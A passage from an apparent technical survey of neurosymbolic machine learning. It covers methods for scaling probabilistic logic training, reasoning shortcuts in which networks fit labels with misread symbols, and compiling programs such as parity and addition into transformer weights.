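Scallop's top-k setting works well when a few derivations have most of the probability, but in sums of many digits the probability can be spread over thousands of derivations. For example, five digits can add up to 22 in 6,000 ways. An untrained network assigns all of them about the same probability, so the three that Scallop keeps with $k = 3$ have about 1/2,000 of the total probability and are almost certainly wrong.

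*Dolphin* (Naik, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares a top-k method with the simpler add-mult method. On sums of 5 to 15 digits, add-mult was 72 percentage points more accurate on average. On handwritten formulas, where the images show digits and operators and the label is the result, top-k was 42 points more accurate. The formula program joins symbols into a string and parses it in several steps, and add-mult's tags don't record which images a result came from. Top-k keeps derivations that list those images, so the gradient reaches the right ones.

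### Running the calculation faster

Another option is to keep the calculation but run it on faster hardware. Neural networks run on graphics processors (GPUs), which do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, while Scallop runs its logic on an ordinary processor. Dolphin uses the ordinary processor only for the symbolic steps, such as working out that 3 + 5 is 8, in normal Python code. It computes the probabilities on the GPU, for a whole batch of training examples together.

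Dolphin's digit-sum program adds one image at a time to a running total and merges equal totals, which is another version of the shortcut above. Dolphin's add-mult tags are exact for this program, as they were for two digits. Dolphin's top-k version gives up some accuracy for speed because it adds the derivations' probabilities, which double-counts on problems like the burglar alarm.

Biberstein, Devietti and colleagues (2025) moved the logic itself to the GPU in *Lobster*. Their compiler accepts existing Scallop-style programs without changes. To keep the tags small, it tracks only one derivation per fact, which they found sufficient for many programs. Across eight applications, Lobster was 5.3 times faster than Scallop on average and more than 100 times faster in the best case. The gain can be much smaller for a whole training run. On Pathfinder, where the system must decide whether dashed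 lines connect two dots in an image, training time fell from 41 hours to 32.

Faster hardware alone cannot overcome exponential growth. If a program has to consider every possible reading of two numbers, adding one digit to each number multiplies the work by 100, so a machine 100 times faster can handle numbers only one digit longer.

In *REASON*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how six larger systems, most of which pair a language model with logical or probabilistic reasoning, divide their running time. The reasoning took between 35% and 64% of it. In AlphaGeometry, which proves geometry theorems, reasoning accounted for 63.8% of the time but only 19.3% of the arithmetic. The table shows why by comparing the GPU's performance on matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks, with its performance on logic.

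| Measure | Matrix multiplication | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of peak computing throughput | 96.8% | 14.7% |
| Arithmetic units in use | 98.4% | 29.3% |
| Data found in the fastest cache | 88.5% | 37.0% |

Logical reasoning reads from scattered places in memory and takes different branches for different data, so most of the chip sits idle. Wan and colleagues designed a co-processor for this kind of work and report that it runs 12 to 50 times faster than desktop and edge GPUs while drawing about 2 watts. Even an infinitely fast reasoning chip would make AlphaGeometry at most 2.8 times faster, because the neural part takes 36% of the running time.

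### Sampling the program's inputs

A program may also be a black box, such as a Python function from someone else's library or a call to a language model. In that case there are no derivations to track, but it is still possible to draw symbols from the network's probabilities, run the program on them and compare the result with the label. The score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE, turns such samples into a gradient:

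$$\nabla P(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\,\mathbb{1}[c(z)=y]\;\nabla \log p(z)\,\big]$$

Here $z$ is a sample of symbols, $p(z)$ its probability under the network, $c(z)$ the program's output and $y$ the label. The estimator makes samples with the right output more likely. It is correct on average (unbiased) but very noisy. With an untrained network and 16 digits, at most about one sample in 29 has the right sum, and even that sample has nearly all its digits wrong.

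In *Data-Efficient Learning with Neural Programs*, Solko-Breslin, Choi and colleagues (2024) proposed ISED (infer, sample, estimate, descend), which uses the same samples as the score-function estimator in a different way. In their example, two images show digits from 0 to 2, and the label, their sum, is 3. The digit reader gives the first image probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for the digits 0, 1 and 2, and the second 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. If the samples are (1, 2), (1, 0) and (2, 1), the score-function estimator averages the log-probabilities of the two that add up to 3 and ignores the third.

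ISED instead treats the samples as a tiny logic program with three rules, such as "if the digits are 1 and 2, the sum is 3". It then estimates the probability of each output:

- For a sum of 3, it gets $0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.45$.
- For a sum of 1, it gets $0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$.

The method rescales these values and compares them with the label, so training raises the first and lowers the second. The wrong sample also contributes to learning, and the method multiplies the probabilities of digits in the same reading, as exact counting does. The result is biased because the method treats outputs it never sampled as impossible.

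With 100 samples per training example, ISED got 94.1% of four-digit sums right, and the score-function estimator got 13.8%. On sixteen-digit sums, ISED reached only 8.1% with 1,600 samples, while IndeCateR+, a less noisy relative of the score-function estimator, reached 83.5%. For each sample, the IndeCateR methods try every possible value of one symbol while holding the others fixed.

The main advantage of sampling is that it works with any program. In one test, a network detected the objects in a photograph and GPT-4o named the type of room from the list of objects. ISED trained the network to 68.6% accuracy with 830 labelled photographs, while a purely neural classifier reached about 37%.

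### Replacing the program with compressed tables

A program with few inputs can be written out as a table with one output for every combination of inputs. For two digits, the table has 100 entries, but for handwritten formulas of seven symbols, with 14 options each, it has about 105 million. Choi, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2025), in *CTSketch*, compress such tables. The addition table shows the idea. Its entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is $a + b$, which is the product of two short vectors:

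$$a + b = \begin{pmatrix} a & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ b \end{pmatrix}$$

Two numbers per row and two per column reproduce the table exactly. Most tables don't compress perfectly, but standard methods find the short vectors that best approximate them and give a bound on the error. The formula table shrinks to 4,704 numbers if each vector has length 8. Training with the compressed table reached 95% accuracy in 70 minutes, while training with the full table was still at around 80% after 90 minutes.

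For longer inputs, the user splits the program into a tree of small programs. A sum of 1,024 digits becomes ten layers of two-number sums. The full table for the last layer would have 21 million entries, but its compressed version has about 18,000.

The compressed tables return the expected value of each partial sum, which CTSketch turns back into a distribution centred on that value. If two images add up to 4 or 10 with equal probability, the next layer receives a distribution centred on 7, even though the sum cannot be 7. The earlier blend of ADD and MULTIPLY had the same flaw. For programs with a limited range of results, another version of CTSketch keeps separate outputs apart. CTSketch uses the tables only in training. At test time it runs the original program on the most probable symbols, so execution is exact. Its main limitation is that someone has to find a suitable way to split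 up the program, and for some programs there may be none.

### The methods on long sums

Choi and colleagues tested several methods on sums of single digits and on the addition of two 15-digit numbers. DeepSoftLog is a logic system in which they could build in exact counting by hand for short sums. A-NeSI trains a second neural network to predict the program's output probabilities. The last row shows the score a digit classifier with 99% accuracy would get. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

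| Method | 4 digits | 16 digits | 64 digits | 256 digits | Two 15-digit numbers | Seconds per epoch (15-digit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scallop | 88.9% | 8.4% | timed out | timed out | timed out | – |
| DeepSoftLog | 94.1% | 2.2% | timed out | timed out | 77.1% | over 1,200 |
| IndeCateR | 92.6% | 83.0% | 44.4% | 0.5% | 69.6% | 23 |
| ISED | 90.8% | 73.5% | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0% | – |
| A-NeSI | 93.5% | 17.1% | 10.4% | 0.9% | 76.8% | 53 |
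| CTSketch | 92.2% | 83.8% | 47.1% | 7.8% | 74.8% | 1.7 |
| 99% reader | 96.1% | 85.2% | 52.6% | 7.6% | 74.0% | – |

A-NeSI and DeepSoftLog did far better at adding two 15-digit numbers than at summing 16 single digits, even though the first task has 30 images and the second only 16. One reason is that the label for the first task gives a digit for every column of the sum, while the label for the second is a single number for all 16 images.

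On sums of 1,024 digits, CTSketch's digit classifier identified 93.7% of individual digits correctly, while A-NeSI's identified only 17.9%. Their accuracy on the totals was similarly low, at 2.7% for CTSketch and 1.2% for A-NeSI. With so many images, a few totals come out right because the misreadings cancel.

Naik and colleagues compared the total time to train on sums with a separate set of programs. Logic Tensor Networks, the fuzzy system from the previous section, puts every combination of digits on the GPU, or $10^{10}$ combinations for ten digits.

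| Seconds to train | 5 digits | 10 digits | 15 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 54 | 105 | 157 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 93 | out of memory | out of memory |
| IndeCateR+ | 417 | 386 | 548 |
| Scallop | 924 | 3,420 | 7,410 |
| ISED | 300 | 2,170 | 9,800 |

Dolphin's time grows in proportion to the number of digits because its program uses the structure of addition. On formulas of up to 19 symbols, where no such shortcut is available, Dolphin took 4.5 hours and Scallop took about 50 hours.

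On sums of two four-digit numbers, the methods that finish now have similar accuracy. *NeSyCat Torch* got 92.0% right, just below the 92.3% expected from a classifier that reads each digit with 99% accuracy, and A-NeSI did slightly better. *DPNL*, which computes exact probabilities, beat the approximate methods on numbers of three or more digits, but only when training was short. A-NeSI catches up with many more epochs, so exact probabilities speed up learning here but don't necessarily make the final classifier more accurate.

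### Gradients from a solver

Some programs search for the best solution, such as the cheapest route across a map. Vlastelica, Paulus and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers*, found a way to train a network through an unmodified solver of this kind. The network predicts costs $w$, and the solver returns the solution $\hat{y}$ with the lowest total cost. For the gradient, the method shifts the costs in the direction that the loss suggests and runs the solver again:

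$$y_\lambda = \text{solver}\Big(w + \lambda \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{y}}\Big), \qquad \text{gradient} = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\,(\hat{y} - y_\lambda)$$

Suppose two roads have predicted costs of 3 and 4. The solver picks the first, written (1, 0), but the second is correct. A loss that counts wrong choices has the derivative (1, −1). With $\lambda = 2$, the shifted costs are 5 and 2, so the solver picks the second road. The gradient is (−0.5, 0.5), so gradient descent raises the first cost and lowers the second. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the shifted costs are 3.25 and 3.75, so the solver still picks the first road and the gradient is zero.

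The method needs only two solver runs per example, and its output is always a valid solution. But it computes the gradient of a smoothed version of the problem, and the quality of that gradient depends on $\lambda$. The method also requires the total cost to be a weighted sum of the choices, and it returns a single solution without estimating how probable the others are.

*Casper* guarantees valid outputs by changing the network's probabilities as little as it can while making sure that the most probable options satisfy the rules. If a network gives three colours probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 and the rules allow only the first, *Casper* returns about 0.405, 0.395 and 0.2. When there are many variables, it sets them one at a time, using extra rules derived in advance so that no choice leaves a later variable without a legal value. Deriving these extra rules can take a lot of computation,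 since in the worst case it involves every subset of the original rules.

On 30-by-30 maps from the game Warcraft, *Casper* always produced a valid path. The exact methods timed out, and the approximate ones produced valid paths less than 7% of the time. A valid answer can still be wrong, however. On Sudoku, *Casper* completed 66% of boards correctly.

### Softening the logic

Two systems from 2026 soften the reasoning and keep every step differentiable. They are meant to replace pipelines in which a network picks its most probable reading of an image and passes it to a planner as fact. If that reading is wrong, the planner can't correct it, and the failed plan provides no gradient for improving the network.

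Wei and AbdAlmageed (2026), in *A Fully Differentiable Neuro-Soft-Symbolic Framework for Perceptual Task Planning*, tested this on Blocksworld, a classic puzzle about rearranging stacked blocks. A network looks at pictures of the start and the goal and estimates the probability $F_{x,y}$ that block $x$ rests on $y$. Only a block with nothing on top can move, and the soft version of this rule is

$$\text{clear}(x) = \prod_{z \neq x} (1 - F_{z,x})$$

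A proposed move takes effect in proportion to its probability and to how clear both blocks are. Gradient descent adjusts the scores of the possible moves for the next three steps until the predicted result matches the goal. The system then picks definite moves, carries them out under the exact rules, and plans the next three steps from the result.

The gradient can also adjust the network while the system plans. On 100 blurred puzzles, the system solved 83 with these adjustments and 59 without them. On clear images, both versions solved all 100. Gradient descent could lower the loss by changing the reading of the puzzle to whatever makes the goal easiest to reach, so a penalty keeps the reading close to the network's first estimate.

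The soft planner is not guaranteed to find a plan. It solved 596 of 600 puzzles, and the same number when given the blocks' true positions, so its failures on clear images come from planning. All four failures involved five blocks, which have only 501 possible arrangements, and an ordinary search would always find the shortest plan. Only 59% of the soft planner's successful plans were the shortest. On Sokoban, where a wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable, it solved 33 of 55. None of its plans contained an illegal move.

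The soft rules also do not compute exact probabilities. If exactly one of two blocks rests on a third, each with probability 0.5, then the third block is certainly not clear, but the formula gives a 0.25 probability that it is. An optional correction pushes the estimates towards states in which each block supports at most one other.

*SoftReason* (AbdAlmageed, 2026) also learns the rules. It answers questions about people in photographs that may require combining two facts, such as finding someone's spouse and then the spouse's birthplace. It stores the estimated truth of every possible fact in a large table and combines facts using soft mixtures of relations. These combinations match an ordinary logical rule only in the limiting case where each mixture reduces to a single relation.

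The system answered 94.3% of the test questions correctly, against 62.4% for the best earlier system in the comparison. However, it chooses from at most 20 candidates per question, and it does not consult its source of facts at test time. It therefore has to get the facts from its trained weights, which makes it hard to tell whether it deduced an answer or recalled it.

Its rule for combining evidence also departs from logic, because it averages over all the candidates when deciding whether some intermediate person links two facts. If one of 20 candidates provides a link of strength 0.9 and the others provide none, the result is $1 - 0.1^{1/20}$, or about 0.11. The right answer may still score highest, but the score no longer measures how likely the conclusion is.

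## Right answers from wrong symbols

Suppose the labels in the digit task give only whether the sum is even or odd. A network that reads every digit $d$ as $9-d$ gets every answer right, because it turns a sum of $s$ into $18-s$, which has the same parity. For example, it reads a 3 and a 5 as a 6 and a 4, and both pairs have an even sum. The program is correct, but the network misreads every digit. The error only shows when someone reuses the network. If ordinary addition replaces the parity rule, the system is right only when the digits add up to 9, which happens for 10 of the 100 possible pairs.

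Such a misreading is called a reasoning shortcut. Gradient descent won't correct it because the loss is already at its minimum, and more training pairs with the same kind of label don't change that.

### Counting the wrong readings

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define a reasoning shortcut by two conditions:

$$\mathcal{L}(p_\theta) = \max_{\theta'} \mathcal{L}(p_{\theta'}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p_\theta(C \mid X) \neq p^*(G \mid X)$$

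Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the average log-probability that the system assigns to the training labels, $X$ is the input, $C$ is the symbols the network predicts, and $G$ is the true symbols. The network fits the labels as well as any network could, but its symbols are wrong.

The simplest shortcuts always make the same mistake on the same symbols, which makes them countable. Let a function $\alpha$ turn the true symbols $g$ into the predicted ones, and let $\beta$ be the program, which turns symbols into an answer. The number of readings that fit the training data is

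$$\sum_{\alpha} \mathbb{1}\big[\,\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}\,\big]$$

The formula assumes that each image shows definite symbols and that the symbols determine the answer. The correct reading always counts toward the total, so a total above 1 means shortcuts exist. For systems that compute exact probabilities, a total of 1 also rules out shortcuts that mix several readings.

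In the parity task, a network that reads each image separately fits the labels if it keeps the parity of every digit or flips the parity of every digit. Either way, it can read each of the ten digits in five ways, so $2 \times 5^{10}$ readings fit, or about 19.5 million. One of them reads every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1.

The total depends on the program, the combinations of symbols in the training data, the readings that the network's design allows, and any extra terms in the loss. Larger tasks have too many readings to check by hand. The overview *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called countrss that writes the conditions as a logical formula and estimates how many solutions it has.

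### Why the full digit sum is safer

When the label is the sum itself and one network reads each image separately, only one mapping $\alpha$ from digits to symbols fits every label. A pair that shows the digit $d$ twice has the label $2d$, so $\alpha(d) + \alpha(d) = 2d$ and therefore $\alpha(d) = d$. The ten pairs of equal digits are thus enough to determine the whole mapping.

This protection depends on the network's design as well as on the rule. A network that processes both images together could read a 3 and a 5 as a 1 and a 7, which also sum to 8. If $n$ pairs of digits have the same sum, there are $n^n$ ways to map those pairs to one another. Multiplying these counts over all 19 sums gives about $5 \times 10^{78}$ mappings that fit every label.

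In their 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues tried both designs on data that included all 100 pairs. They used DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks, and Semantic Loss, which penalises a network for outputs that contradict the rules. For each system they kept 30 runs that fit the labels almost perfectly. When the network processed both images together, 97% of the DeepProbLog runs had learned a shortcut, as had 100% of the Logic Tensor Network runs and 83% of the Semantic Loss runs. When it processed the images separately, none of the runs had learned one.

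The 2025 overview also covers a theorem by Wang and colleagues that extends the argument about equal digits. If one network reads $k$ images separately, and repeating a symbol $k$ times gives a different answer for each symbol, then the symbol error goes to zero as the answer error does. Sums meet this condition, but parity doesn't, because two 0s and two 1s both have an even sum. The guarantee is weak for long inputs because it limits the symbol error only to a multiple of the $k$-th root of the answer error. For an answer error of 1%, that root is 10% with two images and 75% with sixteen.

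A model can still learn some symbols badly from a task without shortcuts. If the label is the larger of two random digits, pairs of equal digits rule out every wrong reading. But only one pair in 100 has the label 0, and the label of any other pair containing a 0 gives little information about the 0.

### When training pairs are missing

In another experiment, Marconato and colleagues trained on only 16 of the 100 pairs: 0+6, 2+8, 4+6, 4+8, 1+5, 3+7, 1+9 and 3+9, each in both orders. The network read the images separately, but this no longer protected it. Even digits never appear with odd ones, so the two groups can go wrong independently. Six readings fit the even digits and six fit the odd ones, or 36 altogether. (The paper gives 49, but its own equations have only 36 solutions.)

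One of the shortcuts reads each digit as the one five places away, so that 0 becomes 5, 1 becomes 6, and 5 becomes 0. Every training pair has one digit below 5 and one digit of 5 or more, so the two errors cancel. If the data later include a 3 paired with a 4, the network gives 17 instead of 7. Over all 100 pairs, it would get half of the sums right.

The table shows average F1 scores for sums and for individual digits. The F1 score combines missed and false identifications into a number from 0 to 100. The reconstruction term makes the network redraw the image from its symbols. The entropy term encourages the network to use all ten digits about equally often.

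| Training signal | DeepProbLog: sums | digits | Semantic Loss: sums | digits | Logic Tensor Networks: sums | digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 85.1 | 0.1 | 99.3 | 0.2 | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| With reconstruction | 79.8 | 0.1 | 99.5 | 0.1 | 76.3 | 0.0 |
| With entropy | 98.1 | 0.1 | 99.4 | 0.1 | 81.9 | 53.9 |
| With labels for 4 and 9 | 84.9 | 0.1 | 99.3 | 21.5 | 98.1 | 0.2 |
| With labels and entropy | 91.9 | 88.0 | 99.4 | 41.5 | 98.2 | 98.6 |
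| With all three | 95.4 | 96.2 | 99.5 | 47.2 | 98.1 | 98.5 |

When trained only on sums, all three systems misread almost every digit. DeepProbLog also got some sums wrong, so its runs only roughly fit the formal definition.

Labels for 4 and 9 should be enough in theory. If 4 is correct, the sums determine 6 and 8, and then 0 and 2, and 9 does the same for the odd digits. But these labels alone did not help DeepProbLog or Logic Tensor Networks, which recovered only after the entropy term was added. The count covers only perfect solutions, which gradient descent may not reach. Semantic Loss improved less, probably because it predicts the sum with a separate neural layer that can compensate for wrong symbols.

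### Driving scenes and changed rules

The third experiment used about 16,000 frames from driving videos. The labels were the permitted actions (move forward, stop, turn left, turn right), and rules derived these from 21 yes-or-no symbols, such as whether there is an obstacle. Marconato and colleagues counted about $10^{691}$ readings that fit the rules for moving forward and stopping alone.

DeepProbLog, trained only on actions, scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on symbols. For some actions, it gave the same set of symbols to every scene. Adding symbol labels raised the symbol score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2. Some of these labels were poor, which limits the symbol score. Adding only the entropy term gave 72.1 on actions and 48.1 on symbols.

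Wrong symbols can cause errors when someone changes the rules, even if they are good enough for predicting the same actions in similar scenes. Suppose a car must stop for pedestrians and red lights, and its network labels pedestrians as red lights. The car still stops when it should. But if the same network is used in an ambulance that is allowed to pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive at pedestrians during emergencies. Formal verification doesn't catch this error, because a proof that the car always stops when its "pedestrian" symbol is on doesn't cover pedestrians that the network labels as red lights.

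### Remedies and their limits

Labelling the symbols is the most direct remedy. If the network processes the whole scene at once, ruling out every shortcut can require labels for every combination of symbols, but processing objects separately lets a few labels carry over. Prototypes need even fewer labels. The network compares each input with the average of a few labelled examples of each symbol. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports very good results with few labels. One example per symbol can reduce the number of shortcuts as much as full labelling if the network's representations of different symbols form separate clusters. According to the 2025 overview by Marconato and colleagues, neither full labelling nor prototypes removed every shortcut on the driving data.

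Training on several tasks that share symbols rules out any reading of the symbols that fails on one of the tasks. Marconato and colleagues tested this with three pairs of digits: 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. A network that reads 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4 still gets every sum right. The products don't determine how the network reads 2, since 2 appears only with 0. All three systems had a digit score of 0 when trained on sums alone, and between 98.3 and 99.8 when trained on both sums and products.

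Choosing the extra task takes care, however. The overview's toy example has two training pairs, 4 with 5 and 3 with 2. Labels for both the sum and the product still allow a wrong reading, although the overview claims they leave only the correct one. A network that reads 4 as 5 and 2 as 3, and vice versa, gets both labels right because neither operation depends on order. A third label, for whether the first or second digit is larger, would exclude this swap.

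Reconstruction needs no labels, and it rules out readings that merge symbols, because a network that reads 3 and 5 as the same symbol can't redraw both. It still allows one-to-one relabellings such as $9-d$ or the shift by five, which is why it failed on the 16 pairs. Redrawing a whole street scene is also much harder than redrawing a digit. A few labelled images are enough to work out what each symbol means and rename it, which fixes one-to-one errors but can't separate merged symbols.

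Sometimes a person can help by adding a rule. In the driving example, a rule that red and green lights are never on together helps distinguish red lights from pedestrians if the data include scenes with a pedestrian and a green light. This isn't an option for addition, because any extra rule would change what addition means.

All of this assumes a fixed program. When training also has to learn the rules, wrong rules can undo the errors from wrong symbols, and there can be vastly more shortcuts. The remedies work less well in this case, and even labels for the symbols don't guarantee that the network learns the right rules.

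### Can a model know which symbols to doubt?

If the data don't determine which reading is right, a model could at least report that it is unsure. In the parity task, an image of a 3 and an image of a 5 could be read as 3 and 5 or, under the $9-d$ reading, as 6 and 4. A well-calibrated model that considers only these two readings would give each a probability of one half.

Most systems can't represent uncertainty between readings of the images that all give the correct label. They assume that the symbols are independent given the input, so they multiply a separate probability for each image. Suppose the label is that the sum of two digits is even, and the images could be either 3 and 5 or 6 and 4. If the network gives equal probability to 3 and 6 for the first image, and to 5 and 4 for the second, the product also gives a quarter each to 3 and 4 and to 6 and 5, whose sums are odd. The probability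 of the correct label drops to one half. Training therefore pushes the network to commit to one reading, and it becomes confident whether or not that reading is correct.

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, proved a general version. Their example is a traffic light with the rule that red and green are never on together. Under independence, the probability that the rule holds is

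$$P = 1 - p(\text{red})\,p(\text{green})$$

Suppose a rule says that two lights can't both be on, and a network predicts each light independently. The probability that the rule holds is 1 only if the network gives one of the lights zero probability of being on. Training on the rule alone therefore makes the network certain that a particular light is off, although it has no evidence about which one. In general, a model that treats symbols as independent satisfies a rule with probability 1 only if it is certain about enough symbols to guarantee the rule whatever the others are.

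They also showed that the best solutions are usually disconnected from one another, which makes training harder. For a sum of 8, reading two images as 3 and 5 is a perfect solution, and so is reading them as 5 and 3. Halfway between these solutions, each image is independently read as 3 or 5 with equal probability, so the probability of a sum of 8 is only one half.

*Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) disputes these conclusions, attributing them to a non-standard version of the loss that leaves out negative examples. In its experiments, assuming independence helped learning by avoiding a winner-take-all effect that occurs when a network learns from labels that allow several options. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues replied in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) with a proof that a model that assumes independence can never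 represent uncertainty over certain combinations of symbols, so its uncertainty can't be used to detect its shortcuts.

The two sides partly address different questions. The parity calculation above holds for any loss, so assuming independence does limit the uncertainty a model can express. But this limit matters little where the labels determine the symbols, as in the full digit sum with separate reading, and the assumption makes the probabilities much faster to compute.

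Two newer methods drop the assumption for the system as a whole. BEARS trains 5 to 10 readers, with a loss term that pushes them towards different symbols, and averages their predictions. If one reader takes pedestrians for red lights and another does the opposite, the average is uncertain about both but still confident about green lights. NeSyDM, from 2026, uses a single diffusion model that starts with every symbol hidden and reveals them in steps. In the parity example, it could first choose between 3 and 6, then pick 5 or 4 to match. Each step can still treat the remaining symbols as independent, so existing fast methods work. According to the 2025 overview by Marconato and colleagues, NeSyDM matches or beats BEARS on calibration and on symbol accuracy when the data shift.

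Both methods leave the shortcuts in place but list doubtful symbols so that a person can label those first. This required fewer labels than asking about the symbols that an independent model was least sure of.

### Large pretrained models

Researchers don't yet know whether large pretrained models have reasoning shortcuts in the formal sense. The definition requires a fixed program with ambiguous labels, and a model that answers directly has no such program. Pretraining may give these models good symbols, since it covers many tasks that share the same concepts, and matching millions of images to captions probably forces a model to distinguish colours and shapes. But the overview cites evidence that they misidentify some basic visual concepts, so using them to label symbols with little effort can add errors.

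Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, can fail in a related way. *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) measured how often a model's final answer was right although its description of the image was wrong or incomplete. For a model with 7 billion weights, the rate ranged from 4.2% to 13.4% across benchmarks. *Chimera* (2025) tested models on diagrams and estimated that they answered from remembered facts instead of the diagram in about 5% of cases. Some answered a complex question correctly but failed to recognise simple elements of the same diagram. In both studies the right answer could come from general knowledge or a good guess, whereas in the digit task it arises because two different readings satisfy the same rule.

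A 2025 study by Stein and colleagues, described in the overview, is closer to the digit case. They prompted language models to extract symbols from an input and write a program that uses them. The models sometimes invented symbols that didn't match the input and still reached high accuracy.

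## Compiling programs directly into transformer weights

A network trained on examples can learn the wrong symbols or the wrong algorithm. A compiler avoids both problems by calculating every weight from the text of a program, without training. The resulting network does what the program specifies, apart from rounding errors.

Bunel and colleagues compiled programs into the tables of a relaxed machine, which they then trained. The compilers in this section instead produce transformer weights. Some compile a single program into a network, while others compile an interpreter that can run any program the network receives as data.

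### From RASP to ALTA

RASP, which Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced in 2021, is a programming language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. Its "select" operation decides which positions each position reads from, as attention does, but every choice is yes or no. Its "aggregate" operation averages the values at the selected positions. To count the ones in 1, 0, 1, 1, a program can select every position, average the bits to get 0.75, and multiply by the length, 4. The feed-forward layer handles calculations on a single position.

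Tracr, a compiler by David Lindner and colleagues (2023), translates RASP programs into the weights of a standard transformer. When a calculation depends on several variables, Tracr stores a table with an entry for every combination of their values. Checking whether five letters spell one of 1,000 known words would take a table of about 12 million entries.

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the table with a list of rules, so the same check needs only 1,000 rules. It also adds loops by using the same weights in every layer and letting the program decide how many layers to run. One example program computes parity, or whether a list has an odd number of ones. Each position stores a parity bit, which starts as the input bit, and a flag for whether it has finished. At every layer, each position reads both values from its left neighbour. If the neighbour has finished and the position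 has not, the position combines the two parity bits and marks itself as finished.

| Input 1, 0, 1 | Parity bits | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 0, 1 | yes, no, no |
| After layer 1 | 1, 1, 1 | yes, yes, no |
| After layer 2 | 1, 1, 0 | yes, yes, yes |

The last bit is the answer for the whole list, which has two ones and therefore parity 0.

The compiler gives each possible value of a variable its own entry in the vector, with a 1 for the current value and 0 for the others. One of the rules for parity is "if this position has not finished, its neighbour has, the neighbour's parity is 1 and this position's parity is 0, set this position's parity to 1". A hidden unit can test this by adding the four matching entries and subtracting 3, which gives 1 if all four conditions hold and zero or less otherwise. The feed-forward layer sets negative values to 0, so the unit outputs exactly 1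 when the rule applies and 0 when it doesn't.

Shaw and colleagues wrote an ALTA program that solves every example in SCAN, the test of translating commands into actions. The program's variables have more than $10^{60}$ possible combinations of values, but the compiled network needs fewer than 2,000 hidden units in its feed-forward layers. ALTA has little support for calculations with real numbers and none for outputs that are probabilities. Its compiled transformers also leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that nearly all language models use. Fitting exact circuits into models that do have it takes extra work. The next section covers two attempts, *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) and *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026).

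Language models can now write weights too. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) gave leading models the description and source code of a game and had them write out the weights of a network to play it. The models first designed a rule-based strategy, then decided which condition each hidden unit should test. Some weights were as large as 1,000, which made the units behave like on/off switches. Every model's ordinary programs scored higher than its networks.

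### Correct weights that training does not find

Compiling an algorithm into a transformer's weights proves that the transformer can run it. If ordinary training then fails, something besides the network's design must contribute to the failure. Shaw and colleagues used this reasoning to study parity, a task on which trained transformers usually fail when lists are longer than those in training.

They wrote three programs. Two go through the list one position per layer, as in the example above, and differ in how a position finds its left neighbour. The "absolute" version looks up the neighbour's position number, while the "relative" version always looks one place to the left. The third program counts all the ones in a single layer and then checks whether the count is odd.

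They trained networks on lists of up to 20 bits and tested them on lists of 21 to 40. In ordinary training, the network saw only inputs and correct outputs. In the other runs it also learned from execution traces, which gave the correct value of every variable before and after each feed-forward step. The table summarises the results.

| Source of the weights | Longer lists, up to 20 ones | Longer lists, more than 20 ones |
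|---|---|---|
| Compiled from any of the three programs | correct | correct |
| Trained on traces, one position at a time, absolute | fails | fails |
| Trained on traces, one position at a time, relative | correct | correct |
| Trained on traces, counting | correct | fails |
| Ordinary training | partly correct | fails |

Traces helped only when the training data used every part of the program. The counting program needs a separate rule for each possible number of ones, and no training list has more than 20, so the data doesn't determine the rules for 21 and above. The absolute version has the same problem with position numbers above 20. The relative version uses the same seven rules at every position, and short lists use all of them.

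Shaw and colleagues turned this into a test that requires no training. They delete every rule, and every condition within a rule, that makes no difference on the training data. If the shortened program still works on the test data, they expect training on traces to generalise. This prediction was right for all three parity programs. They also proved that when nothing can be deleted, the compiled weights are a local optimum of the training objective, in the sense that slightly changing any single weight makes the objective worse. The proof does not guarantee that gradient descent will reach that optimum.

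In these trace experiments, only the feed-forward layers were trained. The compiler supplied all the other weights, including the attention that finds the neighbour, so the results show which rules a network can learn from the data when it already attends to the right positions.

With ordinary training, every kind of transformer tested behaved much like the counting program. Even when shortened, that program has 31 rules, while the relative program has seven. But counting takes one layer and the relative program takes one per position, so training may favour solutions with fewer layers over those with fewer rules. The SCAN results fit this explanation. The compiled program needs up to 512 layers, and adding layers did not help trained transformers, which generalised poorly even with 256 to read the command and 256 to write the actions.

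For addition, they wrote a program that handles numbers of any length, using two more layers than the longer number has digits. The compiled network correctly added every test pair, with numbers of up to 50 digits. The same deletion test suggests that sums of three-digit numbers contain enough information to learn every rule. Shaw and colleagues note that trained transformers still struggle with longer sums unless they receive carefully constructed supervision of the intermediate steps. In both tasks a correct setting of the weights exists, and short examples can be enough to determine it, but gradient descent has not found it from final answers alone.

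### A transformer as a processor

*The New Compiler Stack*, a January 2026 survey, lists small program size and a narrow range of operations as the two main limits of compiled networks. One way around both is to compile an interpreter once and give it programs as data.

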